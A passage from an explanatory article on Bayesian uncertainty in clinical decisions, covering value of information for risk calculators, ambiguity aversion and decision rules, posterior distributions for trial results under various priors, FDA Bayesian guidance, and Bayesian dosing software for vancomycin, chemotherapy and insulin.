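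Of the two men with a mean risk of 0.06, the one whose risk is known to be 0.06 has nothing to learn about it. The other is equally likely to have a risk of 0.01 or 0.11. If he learned which, he would have the biopsy at 0.11, gaining 1.2, and decline it at 0.01, for an average gain of 0.6, compared with 0.2 if he chooses today. A scan that revealed his risk would be worthwhile if its cost and discomfort were equivalent to less than 0.4 of an unnecessary biopsy. Manski credits Phelps and Mushlin (1988) with working out this rule for diagnostic tests.

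The probability of being on the wrong side of the threshold is not a good substitute for this calculation, because it leaves out how much a mistake would lose. If D had a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.03, the chance of a mistake would again be 37%, but perfect information would be worth only 0.0076, a hundredth as much.

The larger difficulty is that a risk calculator's curve may measure the wrong kind of uncertainty. *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson, 2022) calculated the value of perfect information for a model fitted to 1,000 of the GUSTO-I patients. At a threshold of 2%, the model's net benefit was 0.0006 higher than that of treating everyone, and the correct model's would have been 0.0011 higher than that of treating everyone. The value of perfect information was the difference, 0.0005, which is equivalent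 to treating five more patients correctly in every 10,000 with no additional unnecessary treatment. With the full 40,830 patients, the value was below 0.00001. With only 250, the typical model was no better than treating everyone, although the correct model would have been better.

These figures measure what developers could gain by collecting more data for the model. As Sadatsafavi and colleagues stress, the figures don't measure the value of knowing a patient's own true risk, which also depends on things the model leaves out. A calculator fitted to millions of men might give a risk of 0.06 with almost no uncertainty for men with certain characteristics, so its curve would be a spike. A scan might still show that half of those men have a risk of 0.01 and half have a risk of 0.11, and it would be exactly as valuable as it was for the man in the earlier example.

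A wide curve can mislead in the opposite way. It may mean only that the developers had too few patients, which a clinician can't fix during an appointment. The clinician could use a better calculator or set this one aside, and Riley and colleagues consider setting it aside reasonable. But to decide whether to order a scan, the clinician needs to know how well the result would distinguish between patients like this one, and the width of the calculator's curve doesn't show that.

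The full distribution is most useful to people deciding whether to adopt a model. In the classical theory, even they should use the model with the highest expected net benefit now and treat further research as a separate question. Sadatsafavi and colleagues explain that the two decisions can be separated only if the decision-makers are neutral about risk and can reverse their decision at no cost. In practice, hospitals that drop a model can't recover what they spent on rewriting guidelines and building it into electronic records. If a panel finds that perfect information would be worth as much as the model's whole expected gain, it has a good reason to wait for more data.

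### What the clinician knows and the software doesn't

Clinicians often know things that a calculator doesn't take into account. Supporters of showing distributions argue that clinicians can combine this knowledge with a distribution but not with a single number. Whether that is true depends on the kind of knowledge.

Clinicians don't need the full distribution to take a patient's values into account. Those values determine the decision threshold, and the clinician can compare any threshold with the mean risk. An example from Riley and colleagues seems to show otherwise. A model estimates a man's risk of prostate cancer at 0.005, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.10. He may be content to skip the biopsy if he is 85 and has several other illnesses, but if he is 40 and healthy, the upper figure may worry him enough to ask for more information.

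The younger man has a point, but it is mostly about the mean. If his uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on the log-odds scale, an interval from 0.001 to 0.10 implies a mean risk of about 0.02, four times the 0.005 he was given. With a biopsy threshold of 0.01, he should decline at a risk of 0.005 and accept at 0.02. If the calculator had given him 0.02, he could have chosen the biopsy without the interval.

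Clinicians don't need the full distribution to account for a test result that the calculator didn't use, either. *Risk Predictions*, a course chapter from the University of California, San Francisco, describes the usual method, which is to multiply the odds of disease before the test by the result's *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is how many times more common the result is in people with the disease than in people without it. A result with a ratio of 3 raises a risk of 0.047 to about 0.13. If the likelihood ratio is the same at every level of risk, as clinicians often assume, the answer is exactly the same whether they start with the whole distribution or only its mean.

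The full distribution can change the right decision when the clinician has further evidence about the risk itself. Suppose a calculator gives a risk of 0.10, the treatment threshold is 0.15, and the clinician's hospital has audited 100 similar patients, 20 of whom had the event. To combine the calculator's estimate with the audit, the clinician has to know how much evidence the estimate is based on. If it is equivalent to 20 patients, the combined estimate is 22/120, or 0.18, and the clinician should treat. If it is equivalent to 2,000 patients, the combined estimate is 220/2,100, or 0.10, and the clinician should not. Both calculations assume that the hospital's patients have the same underlying risk as those in the calculator's data, which the clinician may doubt.

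Here the spread changes the decision, though one extra number is enough to convey it. *Effective sample size* (Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring the uncertainty of an individual prediction by the number of people like the patient whose results would give an equally precise estimate. The usual advice is to describe a risk as a number out of "100 people like you", which doesn't show how much data the estimate came from. By a rough calculation, Sam's prediction with the flat prior has an effective sample size of about 90, although the model was fitted to 500 people.

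Clinicians may not combine the evidence well. Manski summarises many psychological studies in which statistical predictions were usually more accurate than clinical judgement, even when clinicians had facts the statistical method left out. He doesn't think this settles the case for following guidelines, which may ignore important facts about a patient. But the studies do suggest that clinicians shouldn't adjust a curve by eye. They would do better to enter the 20 events in 100 patients and let the software do the addition, much as THOMAS did with its users' priors.

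### Are unknown odds worse than known ones?

The man whose risk is either 0.01 or 0.11 might feel worse off than the man whose risk is known to be 0.06. Preferring known odds to unknown ones is called *ambiguity aversion*. If this preference is reasonable, the expected-utility argument leaves out something the patient cares about, and a clinician who shows only the mean hides it.

The usual argument that it is an error comes from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins the prize. They therefore seem to think that red has less than an even chance in the second urn, and that black does too. But the two chances must add up to one, so no assignment of probabilities justifies the preference.

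The defence is that a person may have no probabilities to be consistent about. Manski argues that a subjective distribution is itself a form of knowledge, which a clinician may not have. In his example from US data, white men aged 50 live another 29.7 years on average, and about a third of white men have high blood pressure. From these figures, a clinician can conclude only that a 50-year-old white man with high blood pressure has a remaining life expectancy of between 15.6 and 42.0 years. Assuming that high blood pressure shortens life, and limiting how far black and white men can differ, narrows the range to between 16.3 and 25.4 years, but the data don't favour any value within it.

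Manski compares three rules for a clinician who knows only a range for a patient's risk. A Bayesian clinician puts a distribution over the range and uses its mean. The *maximin* rule chooses the option whose worst case is least bad. The *minimax-regret* rule chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The table applies them to a man with a biopsy threshold of 0.05 and a risk between 0.01 and 0.11, assuming the Bayesian's mean is 0.04.

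| Rule | Treats the risk as | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.04, the mean | No biopsy |
| Maximin | 0.11, the top of the range | Biopsy |
| Minimax regret | 0.06, the midpoint | Biopsy |

Manski holds that none of the three rules is uniquely correct. His practical objection to the Bayesian rule is that a badly chosen prior can lead to a bad decision, which its advocates in medicine seldom mention. The maximin rule also has a serious drawback. A model has wider intervals for kinds of patients who were scarce in its data, so a clinician who always acted on the upper end of the interval would biopsy those patients more often simply because researchers had studied fewer of them.

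If ambiguity aversion is reasonable, it supports showing a range more than a curve, since maximin and minimax regret use only the ends of the range. But the ends of a 95% credible interval are not firm limits, because they come from a distribution that a clinician who rejects the Bayesian rule has no reason to trust. A 99% interval would also have a higher upper end and might lead to a different choice.

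The case for considering ambiguity is stronger for a health system than for one patient. If a calculator's risk is wrong, it is wrong for every similar patient, so the errors don't cancel out. Manski shows that a planner who follows the minimax-regret rule and doesn't know which of two treatments is better should randomly assign some patients to each. In the biopsy example, 60% of patients would have a biopsy. The largest possible regret would then be 0.48 per patient, compared with 0.8 if every patient had a biopsy and 1.2 if none did. The planner would also learn from the results which option was better. Manski accepts that individual clinicians may be unwilling to choose at random outside a trial. He suggests that guidelines could instead tolerate more variation between clinicians, who may reasonably read the same uncertain evidence differently.

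## How can a trial's result be shown as a distribution?

Clinicians usually learn how well a treatment works from a trial report that gives an estimated effect and a 95% interval. These numbers are generally enough to draw an approximate posterior distribution for the effect.

### From a hazard ratio to a curve

Efthimiou and colleagues use a trial in children and young adults with a first relapse of acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. One group received the drug blinatumomab before a transplant, and the other received more chemotherapy. The hazard ratio for relapse or death was 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 1.03), which means that the rate of these events was 30% lower with blinatumomab. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, and the investigators reported that the result was not statistically significant.

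The conversion uses natural logarithms, because uncertainty about a hazard ratio is close to a normal distribution on the log scale. It takes four steps:

1. The logarithm of 0.70 is −0.357, and the logarithms of 0.47 and 1.03 are −0.755 and 0.030.
2. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations of a normal curve, so the standard deviation is (0.030 + 0.755)/3.92, or 0.200. With a flat prior, the posterior is a normal curve with mean −0.357 and standard deviation 0.200.
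3. No effect is a log hazard ratio of 0, which is 1.78 standard deviations above the mean. About 96% of the curve lies below that point, so the probability of any benefit is 96%.
4. A 20% reduction in hazard is a ratio of 0.80, whose logarithm is −0.223. About 75% of the curve lies below it.

Efthimiou and colleagues give 96% and 74%, and the one-point gap is probably due to rounding. The curve adds no information to the three published numbers, but it shows probabilities that most readers couldn't work out from them. For example, blinatumomab has a 90% probability of cutting the hazard by at least 10% and a 5% probability of cutting it by at least half.

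*Perioperative haemodynamic therapy for major gastrointestinal surgery* (Ryan, Harrison and colleagues, 2019) plots a trial's result as a single line, with the size of the effect on the horizontal axis and the probability of an effect at least that large on the vertical axis. The data come from OPTIMISE, a trial of 734 high-risk surgical patients in which staff gave half the patients fluids and heart drugs according to measurements of the heart's output. The relative risk of complications or death was 0.84 (0.70 to 1.01). The line shows a 97% probability of some benefit and a 28% probability that the relative risk is below 0.8.

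### Sceptics and enthusiasts

The flat prior is only one choice. A *sceptical prior* is centred on no effect and gives little probability to large benefits. An *enthusiastic prior* is centred on the benefit the investigators hoped for and leaves a small probability, often 5%, that there is no benefit. Spiegelhalter (2004), in *Incorporating Bayesian Ideas into Health-Care Evaluation*, recommends looking at a "community of priors". Readers can then check whether a trial that looks positive would persuade a reasonable sceptic, or whether one that looks negative would persuade a reasonable enthusiast.

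Spiegelhalter measures priors and trials in the same unit, the number of events. In a balanced trial, the standard deviation of a log hazard ratio is about 2 divided by the square root of the number of events. The standard deviation of 0.200 for blinatumomab therefore corresponds to about 100 relapses or deaths. A prior can also be expressed as a number of events, which sets its weight in the posterior mean.

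The table applies four priors to the blinatumomab trial. The mild sceptic's prior, which Efthimiou and colleagues used in their own sensitivity analysis, gives a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.41 and 2.42. The firm sceptic's prior gives a 5% probability to a ratio below 0.70. The enthusiast's prior is centred on 0.70 and gives a 5% probability to a ratio above 1.

| Prior | Worth in events | Hazard ratio at centre of posterior | Probability of any benefit | Probability of at least a 20% reduction |
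|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0.70 | 96% | 75% |
| Mild sceptic | 20 | 0.74 | 95% | 66% |
| Firm sceptic | 85 | 0.82 | 90% | 42% |
| Enthusiast | 85 | 0.70 | 99% | 82% |

All four readers should think that blinatumomab probably helps. They disagree about whether it helps by at least 20%, and a report that gave only the 96% would hide that disagreement. Efthimiou and colleagues call their sceptical prior strong, but it has only a fifth of the trial's weight.

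The calculation is quick enough for a display to redraw the curve as the reader moves a slider from a sceptical prior to an enthusiastic one. Efthimiou and colleagues ran one of their own analyses with a family of priors controlled by a single number, which a slider could set. Their web app has no slider because it always uses an uninformative prior. The user enters either the events and patients in each group or a published estimate with its interval, then a reference effect such as 0.80, and the app draws the posterior. To use a different prior, a reader could combine it with the trial by hand and enter the result in place of the trial's estimate. For the firm sceptic, that would be 0.82 with an interval from 0.62 to 1.10.

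A sceptical prior was useful in CHART, a British lung cancer trial of radiotherapy given three times a day for twelve consecutive days. The trial's monitoring committee saw the results every year.

| Year | Deaths | Ordinary hazard ratio | Hazard ratio with sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 78 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 1993 | 192 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 1994 | 275 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 1995 | 379 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
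| 1996 | 444 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The sceptical prior here carried as much weight as data from 110 deaths. In 1993 the p value was 0.001, and a conventional rule might well have stopped the trial while the estimate was still much too optimistic, but the committee let it continue. CHART is only one trial, which Spiegelhalter chose as an illustration, and a sceptical prior would have been misleading if the early estimate had been right.

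Past trials give some idea of how much scepticism is reasonable. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) analyses 23,747 results from the Cochrane database of medical reviews and estimates that a result that only just reaches significance overstates the true effect by a factor of 1.7 on average. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) repeats the exercise for 178 placebo comparisons from phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually precede approval, and finds a factor of only 1.15. Dividing blinatumomab's log hazard ratio by these factors and converting back gives hazard ratios of about 0.81 and 0.73. A reader who wants a prior based on evidence therefore still has to decide which past trials the blinatumomab trial resembles.

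### A benefit large enough to matter

Efthimiou and colleagues judge some trials against a *smallest worthwhile effect*, as THOMAS did. One of these trials added the drug cetuximab to chemotherapy for colorectal cancer that had spread. The hazard ratio for death was 0.88 (0.77 to 1.00), with a p value of 0.04. Median survival was 19.9 months with cetuximab and 18.6 without, and side effects were 15 to 20% more common with it. The probability that cetuximab prolongs survival is 98%, but the probability that it cuts the hazard by at least 20% is only 8%. A reader who sorted trials by significance would accept cetuximab and reject blinatumomab, even though blinatumomab has a 74% probability of cutting the hazard by at least 20%.

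The same calculation was then repeated for several hundred published results, mainly with uninformative priors. In 26 (15%) of 169 non-significant primary outcomes from trials in leading general journals in 2021, the probability that the new treatment was better exceeded 90%. In 25 (11%) of 234 significant survival results from cancer trials, the probability of a hazard ratio of 0.80 or lower was below 50%. Sceptical priors changed the counts only slightly, as expected from a prior that carries about as much information as 20 events.

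Readers could have found the 25 results in the second count from the point estimates alone, because with a flat prior the probability of a ratio below 0.80 is under 50% exactly when the estimate is above 0.80. The distribution adds more when the estimate is below 0.80. A hazard ratio of 0.75 with an interval from 0.57 to 0.99 gives a 68% probability of a worthwhile effect, while the same ratio with an interval from 0.70 to 0.80 gives 97%. Someone who has to choose now might treat in both cases, but only the first result leaves much reason to run another trial.

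The figure of 0.80 comes from a 2014 American Society of Clinical Oncology recommendation for solid tumours that have spread. Efthimiou and colleagues used it for every cancer in the set, including blood cancers, and concede that the choice was largely arbitrary. The same hazard ratio can also mean very different benefits, depending on how many patients would survive anyway. A ratio of 0.80 raises two-year survival from 15% to 22%, but from 90% to only 92%. A display that asks the reader for a smallest worthwhile effect should probably ask for it in patients per hundred.

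### No effect, or too little information

A non-significant result can mean that the treatment does almost nothing or that the trial was too small to tell. *A re-analysis of 150 women's health trials* (Hemming, Melo and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of each kind. INFANT, with 46,614 births, tested computerised interpretation of babies' heart traces. Newborns did badly in 0.73% of births with it and 0.74% without. The second trial compared two ways of giving misoprostol, a drug that induces labour, and 47 of 73 women in one group had a vaginal birth against 48 of 73 in the other. The investigators of both trials took their results as evidence of similarity.

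A rough posterior for each trial shows how the two trials differ. In INFANT, the difference is almost certainly less than half a percentage point either way. In the misoprostol trial, there is about a 5% probability that the difference is that small and about a 62% probability that one method is better by more than four points. Hemming and colleagues re-analysed 102 non-significant trials and found 94 inconclusive by their criteria. Only two gave strong evidence that any effect was trivial.

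Their definition of trivial, half a percentage point either way, is only an illustration. In INFANT, it would count preventing two-thirds of the bad outcomes as trivial, because so few newborns had one.

In *Bayesian statistical inference enhances the interpretation of contemporary randomized controlled trials*, Wijeysundera, Austin and colleagues (2009) had already found the same pattern in 88 trials from 2004. In nine of the 39 positive trials, the probability that the treatment cut the risk or hazard by at least a fifth was below 70%. In 15 of the 49 negative trials, the probability of some benefit was above 80%. Their sceptical prior gave a 5% probability to any effect larger than the one the investigators had assumed when planning the trial. A drawback is that more optimistic assumptions made the prior less sceptical.

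### Two outcomes at once

Most treatments also do harm, which a curve for one outcome doesn't show. The ELAN trial studied people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots, who had just had a stroke. Anticoagulants help prevent another stroke but can cause bleeding in the brain, so doctors have traditionally waited before starting them. In ELAN, early treatment began within 48 hours of a minor or moderate stroke, or on day six or seven after a major one. Within 30 days, 1.4% of the early group and 2.5% of the late group had another stroke caused by a clot, according to *Stroke in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation*. Efthimiou and colleagues estimated a 96% probability that early treatment reduces this risk.

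The analysis represented the fear of bleeding with a sceptical prior, centred on a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of brain haemorrhage with early treatment. By a rough calculation, a clinician with that prior began about 81% sure that the increase was at least half a point. After the trial, that probability was 7%, which should reassure even a worried clinician. It was about 2% with an uninformative prior and 0.2% with an enthusiastic one.

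A posterior can also give the probability of two outcomes together, which two separate intervals can't. Efthimiou and colleagues calculate an 81% probability that early treatment prevents at least 0.5 strokes per 100 patients without adding 0.5 or more haemorrhages. The haemorrhage condition alone has a probability of 97.6%, so if the two effects are independent, the stroke condition has a probability of about 83% (0.81 ÷ 0.976). The independence assumption hardly matters here, because with these two probabilities the joint probability would be between 81% and 83% however the effects were related.

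The joint statement treats each limit as all-or-nothing, so early treatment that prevented 0.4 strokes per 100 patients and caused no bleeding would count as a failure. Efthimiou and colleagues therefore added a simple decision analysis, which weights the two risks by severity and adds them up. The probability that early treatment is better is 95% if a haemorrhage is as bad as a stroke, 91% if it is twice as bad, and 87% if it is three times as bad.

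The average gain from early treatment may be the same in all three cases, even though the probabilities fall. Suppose the best estimate is that early treatment makes no difference to bleeding, with a standard deviation of a quarter of a percentage point. The expected gain is then 1.1 weighted events per 100 patients whatever weight bleeding is given, and a heavier weight only widens the distribution around it. This assumption reproduces all three published probabilities. If it is right, a clinician who has to choose should start early in all three cases, and the falling probabilities mostly reflect how little information ELAN could provide about a rare complication.

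*Net Benefit of Early Anticoagulation for Stroke With Atrial Fibrillation*, a separate analysis of 1,966 ELAN participants, weighted a wider set of clots and bleeds. It estimates that early treatment prevents about two weighted events per 100 people, but doesn't rule out no benefit or a small net harm.

### The 95% rule under another name

With a flat prior, when the estimate favours the treatment, the probability of benefit is approximately one minus half the two-sided p value. Blinatumomab's p value is about 0.075, so its probability of benefit is about 1 − 0.0375, or 0.96. *Frequentist-calibrated Bayesian group sequential design with dynamic borrowing* (2026) shows that a flat prior also makes the Bayesian rule the same as the conventional test in trials with interim analyses.

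This makes the re-analysis by Efthimiou and colleagues less surprising. The 26 "negative" outcomes with a probability of benefit above 90% are roughly those that favoured the treatment with a p value between 0.05 and 0.20. The probability of benefit exceeded 97% in every positive cancer trial because a p value below 0.05 guarantees it.

Reporting probabilities can also easily bring back a cut-off looser than the usual p < 0.05. Hemming and colleagues call a probability above 95% strong evidence, which corresponds to a p value of about 0.10. When they raised the cut-off to 97.5%, the number of non-significant trials with strong evidence fell from eight to two. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes two intensive care trials, with p values of 0.09 and 0.06, as "decisive evidence" because their probabilities of benefit were 96% and 98%.

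The OPTIMISE trial is a reason for caution about a high probability of benefit. Ryan and colleagues found a 96.9% probability of benefit with a flat prior and 99.5% with a prior based on 21 earlier studies, most of them small and favourable. They acknowledged that this prior was too optimistic for the treated group. *Cardiac index-guided therapy to maintain optimised postinduction cardiac index in high-risk patients* reports that the later OPTIMISE II trial, with 2,498 patients, found no reduction in infections. Infections are a narrower outcome, so this doesn't directly contradict the 96.9%, but most multicentre trials of the approach have also found no benefit.

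Efthimiou and colleagues say that they don't want a threshold on posterior probabilities to replace the one on p values. Readers may invent one anyway, and they are more likely to do so when shown a single percentage than when shown the line that Ryan and colleagues drew.

### What the FDA's guidance would let readers see

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2026 uses a threshold because a regulator has to decide whether to approve a drug. A trial succeeds if Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. The sponsor can justify c in more than one way, and the choice affects what a reader can conclude from a reported probability of 98%.

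One option is to set the probability threshold c so that an ineffective drug would succeed no more than 2.5% of the time, which suits trials with uninformative priors. The result is then a conventional test in Bayesian form. Another is to interpret the probability directly, so that 98% means a 2% chance that the drug doesn't work. The FDA allows this only when the prior accurately summarises what people knew before the trial. Sponsors can also set the effect threshold a at the smallest benefit that would outweigh the drug's risks.

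In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek describe the second option as a major break from the past, since the agency no longer insists on the conventional limit on false positives when a prior carries real information. They want sponsors to state the prior clearly and readers to be able to judge its influence. Gelman's *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* discusses a warier commentary in the same journal by Evans, Fleming, Janes and Dodd, who worry that sponsors will pick favourable priors and that conclusions will depend on assumptions nobody can check. Gelman answers that the prior is also evidence, but agrees that every analysis with an informative prior should appear beside one without it.

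Lee, Harrell, LaVange and Spiegelhalter, who support the guidance, praise Bayesian methods for answering directly whether a drug works. Gelman thinks this is the wrong question, because effects vary between people and their size is what matters. On that view, a display that leads with the probability of any benefit emphasizes the least useful part of the curve.

The draft recommends that sponsors describe the posterior distribution in their study reports and show how the results change under other reasonable priors. This would resemble the table of four priors above, but the reports go to the regulator, and most clinicians will see at most the product label. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, has asked the FDA how labels should present Bayesian findings (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs*).

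### Average benefit and a patient's own

The statement "There is a 97% probability that the treatment is better" is about an average. Efthimiou and colleagues warn that a reader may take it to mean that the treatment has a 97% chance of helping a particular patient, and they recommend adding "on average". They did not test whether this wording helps.

The OPTIMISE trial shows how large the error can be. Complications or death occurred in 43.4% of patients under usual care and 36.6% under the new approach. Even if these were the exact true risks, the new approach could prevent these outcomes in anywhere from 7% to 43% of patients. The share would be 7% if the new approach never caused a complication or death that usual care would have avoided. It can't exceed 43%, because only 43% of patients have these outcomes under usual care. The trial can't show where in that range the true share lies,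 since nobody receives both kinds of care.

In a related calculation, Ryan and colleagues simulate pairs of future patients, one treated and one not. In about 28% of pairs only the untreated patient has a complication, and in about 21% only the treated patient does. In the remaining half, both have the same result. A clinician who saw these figures next to the 97% would be much less likely to promise a patient that the treatment will work.

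## How can a patient's own drug parameters be shown at the bedside?

Dosing software calculates a posterior for one patient, usually for drug clearance, whereas a trial's posterior describes an average over many patients. Pharmacologists call this use of the software *model-informed precision dosing*. Clinicians use it mainly for vancomycin, an antibiotic for serious infections. Too high a dose of vancomycin can damage the kidneys. In *Awareness, use, attitudes, and implementation challenges of Bayesian dose prediction software*, a 2026 survey, 94% of the 102 respondents who used such software used it for vancomycin.

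### From a population to one patient

The effect of vancomycin depends on *exposure*, the average concentration in the blood multiplied by 24 hours. Exposure equals the daily dose divided by the clearance, so a patient who receives 2,000 mg a day and clears 4 litres an hour has an exposure of 500 mg·h/L.

The usual target exposure is 400 to 600. In 2020, guidelines began to recommend aiming for it directly, according to *The Significance of Bayesian Pharmacokinetics in Dosing for Critically Ill Patients*. Until then, doctors aimed for a concentration of 10 to 20 mg/L just before the next dose, which is a poor guide to exposure. *Augmented Renal Clearance in Severe Infections* cites a study in which every patient with more than 9 mg/L at that point already had an exposure above 400.

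The software starts from a *population model*. Researchers build one by measuring drug levels in many patients and estimating the typical clearance, how it changes with characteristics such as kidney function, and how much it still varies between patients with the same characteristics. *Hierarchical Bayesian estimation for continual learning during model-informed precision dosing* (2025) points out that, for a new patient, this variation between people becomes uncertainty about one person, which is the prior.

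Suppose the typical clearance for patients like this one is 4 L/h, and about two-thirds of them have a clearance between 2.7 and 6.0. The patient receives a first dose of 1,500 mg, which spreads through about 50 litres, so the concentration starts at 30 mg/L. Twelve hours later it should be 18.6 mg/L if the clearance is 2 L/h, 11.5 if it is 4, and 7.1 if it is 6. The laboratory reports 11.5. If the measurement is accurate to about 15%, the posterior probability that this patient's clearance is between 3.5 and 4.6 L/h is about two-thirds.

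Dividing a dose by each possible clearance gives a distribution of exposure for that dose. The table shows rough results for several doses.

| Daily dose | Exposure at the best estimate | Below 400 | 400 to 600 | Above 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 mg, before the blood level | 500 | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| 2,000 mg, after the blood level | 500 | 6% | 83% | 11% |
| 1,750 mg, after the blood level | 438 | 27% | 72% | 1% |
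| 2,250 mg, after the blood level | 563 | 1% | 66% | 33% |

The first two rows have the same dose and the same best estimate, but the chance of reaching the target is twice as high in the second. A clinician who saw only the estimate of 500 wouldn't know whether another blood sample was worth taking. The probabilities also help clinicians choose a dose. A clinician who is particularly worried about the patient's kidneys might prefer 1,750 mg and accept a larger risk of undertreating the infection.

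Without a population model, a clinician needs two drug levels, one after the third dose and one before the fourth, when concentrations have settled into a steady pattern. Bayesian programs need only one level, taken within 24 to 48 hours of starting treatment.

### Two possible clearances

Suppose a patient in intensive care is equally likely to have a clearance of 2 or 6 L/h. Both are plausible, because severe illness can damage the kidneys or make them work unusually fast. At the mean clearance of 4 L/h, 2,000 mg a day would give an exposure of 500, which is on target. But the patient's actual exposure would be either 1,000 or 333, and both are off target.

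A dose of 1,000 mg would give an exposure of 500 if the clearance is 2 L/h and 167 if it is 6. A dose of 3,000 mg would give 1,500 or 500. Each has a 50% chance of reaching the target, but neither is clearly better than 2,000 mg. The probability of reaching the target counts exposures of 333 and 1,500 as equal failures, although 1,500 could seriously harm a patient whose kidneys are already struggling. A clinician might reasonably start with the middle dose, but should know that it is a compromise and take a blood sample soon. Twelve hours after a first dose of 1,500 mg, the level would be about 18.6 mg/L if the clearance is 2 L/h and 7.1 mg/L if it is 6, so a sample then would almost settle which clearance is right.

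The earlier rule that only the mean matters for choosing a treatment holds when the expected gain is linear in the patient's risk. Too much or too little vancomycin does harm, so the gain is not linear in clearance, and the spread of the clearance estimate can change the best dose. Software could calculate the expected harm of each dose and show the best one, but someone would first have to decide how bad kidney damage is compared with an untreated infection.

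### One value or the whole posterior

According to *Free and Open-Source Posologyr Software for Bayesian Dose Individualization*, most dosing programs find a patient's most probable parameter values and base every prediction on those, which discards the spread of other plausible values. Posologyr, a free program, can return the full posterior distribution.

The most probable clearance doesn't necessarily give the most probable exposure. In the first example, before the blood level is measured, the clearance curve is lopsided and peaks at 3.4 L/h, which predicts an exposure of 587 on 2,000 mg a day. The exposure curve peaks at 426. The peak moves because converting clearance to exposure stretches some parts of the curve and squeezes others. The probability of an exposure between 400 and 600 is 39% whichever curve is used.

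Maier, Hartung and colleagues (2019) examined what this means for cancer patients in *Bayesian data assimilation to support informed decision-making in individualised chemotherapy*. Drugs such as paclitaxel reduce the number of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria. Doctors grade the fall from 0 (none) to 4 (life-threatening). Grade 0 is also undesirable, since patients whose counts don't fall tend to do worse, perhaps because the dose was too low.

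The researchers simulated a patient on paclitaxel, with a neutrophil count every third day. They used the first two three-week cycles of treatment to predict the effect of four possible doses in the third.

| Dose in the third cycle | Grade predicted from the most probable values | Prediction from the full posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 10% higher | 2 | More than 5% risk of grade 4 |
| Standard | 2 | 8% risk of grade 4 |
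| 15% lower | 1 | 96% chance of grades 1 to 3, 3% of grade 0, 1% of grade 4 |
| 30% lower | 0 | 74% chance of grades 1 to 2, 15% of grade 0, 11% of grades 3 to 4 |

The most probable values gave no reason to choose between the standard dose and the higher one, and did not show the 8% risk. They also predicted grade 0 for the lowest dose, although the posterior probability of that grade is only 15%. The full posterior favours the 15% reduction, but Maier and colleagues prefer the 30% reduction if the doctor also wants to avoid grade 3. If the patient reached grade 4 on the standard dose, the posterior gives a 68% chance of it happening on day 12.

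A method that needs less computation fits a normal curve around the most probable parameter values. In another simulated patient, it underestimated the risk of grade 4 because the true posterior for the drug's effect was skewed.

Maier, Hartung and colleagues (2020) turned the probabilities into a dosing rule in a follow-up paper, *Reinforcement learning and Bayesian data assimilation for model-informed precision dosing in oncology*. The program chooses the dose with the lowest weighted risk, defined as one-third of the probability of grade 0 plus two-thirds of the probability of grade 4. In the table, the 15% reduction has a weighted risk of 1.7%, while the standard dose and the 30% reduction both have risks of 5% or more.

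They tested the rule over six cycles in 1,000 virtual patients. When a program used the most probable values, grade 4 became more common from cycle to cycle, even though the program received new blood counts. With the full posterior, both grade 0 and grade 4 became much less common in the later cycles.

Both studies test the full posterior under favourable conditions, because the researchers simulated the patients with the same kind of model that made the predictions. Real patients miss doses, take other drugs and drop out. The difference between the methods in the follow-up may come from their goals as well as from the posterior. Programs that use the most probable values typically aim for a target concentration, while the new rule directly penalised the two outcomes that the researchers then counted.

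### Dosing insulin from a forecast range

STAR (Stochastic Targeted) is an intensive care program that uses a whole range of parameter values, which nurses don't have to interpret. Critically ill patients often have high blood glucose. Insulin lowers it, but too much causes dangerously low glucose (hypoglycaemia). The unknown parameter is *insulin sensitivity*, meaning how strongly a patient's glucose responds to insulin, and it can change within hours.

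*Pilot proof of concept clinical trials of Stochastic Targeted (STAR) glycemic control* describes a program that estimates a patient's insulin sensitivity every hour from recent glucose measurements. A second model, built from past patients, forecasts the range in which the sensitivity may lie over the next one to three hours. STAR then calculates the range of glucose levels that each combination of insulin and nutrition could produce. The version described in *Pilot trial of STAR in the medical ICU* (Fisk, Le Compte and colleagues, 2012) allowed at most a 5% risk of glucose falling below 80 mg/dl.

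As a simplified example, suppose a patient's glucose is 140 mg/dl. Each unit of insulin will most probably lower it by 10, but there is a 5% chance that each unit will lower it by more than 15. The limit allows four units, which will most probably lower glucose to 100, with a 5% chance of glucose below 80. A program that used only the most probable sensitivity and aimed for 90 would give five units, with a 5% chance of glucose below 65.

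The first pilot trial treated seven patients for about 660 hours in total, and the medical intensive care pilot treated 13. Christchurch Hospital in New Zealand later made STAR its standard care. *Improved risk-based glycemic control for critically ill patients* (Uyttendaele, Knopp and colleagues, 2020) audited the first 200 treatment episodes with a newer forecasting model. Another conference abstract, *Stochastic Targeted (STAR) glycemic control* (Uyttendaele, Knopp and colleagues, 2020), reports that risk-based dosing significantly improved both safety and glucose control.

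These results are encouraging, but they come from the program's own developers and concern glucose levels more than survival. Good glucose control may not be enough to save lives. *Second pilot trials of the STAR-Liege protocol for tight glycemic control* cites reductions in deaths of up to 45% with tight control, but also a high risk of hypoglycaemia and failures to repeat the good results. *3D kernel-density stochastic model for more personalized glycaemic control* also describes a mixed record, and attributes it to protocols that don't allow for differences between patients, which is the problem STAR is meant to solve.

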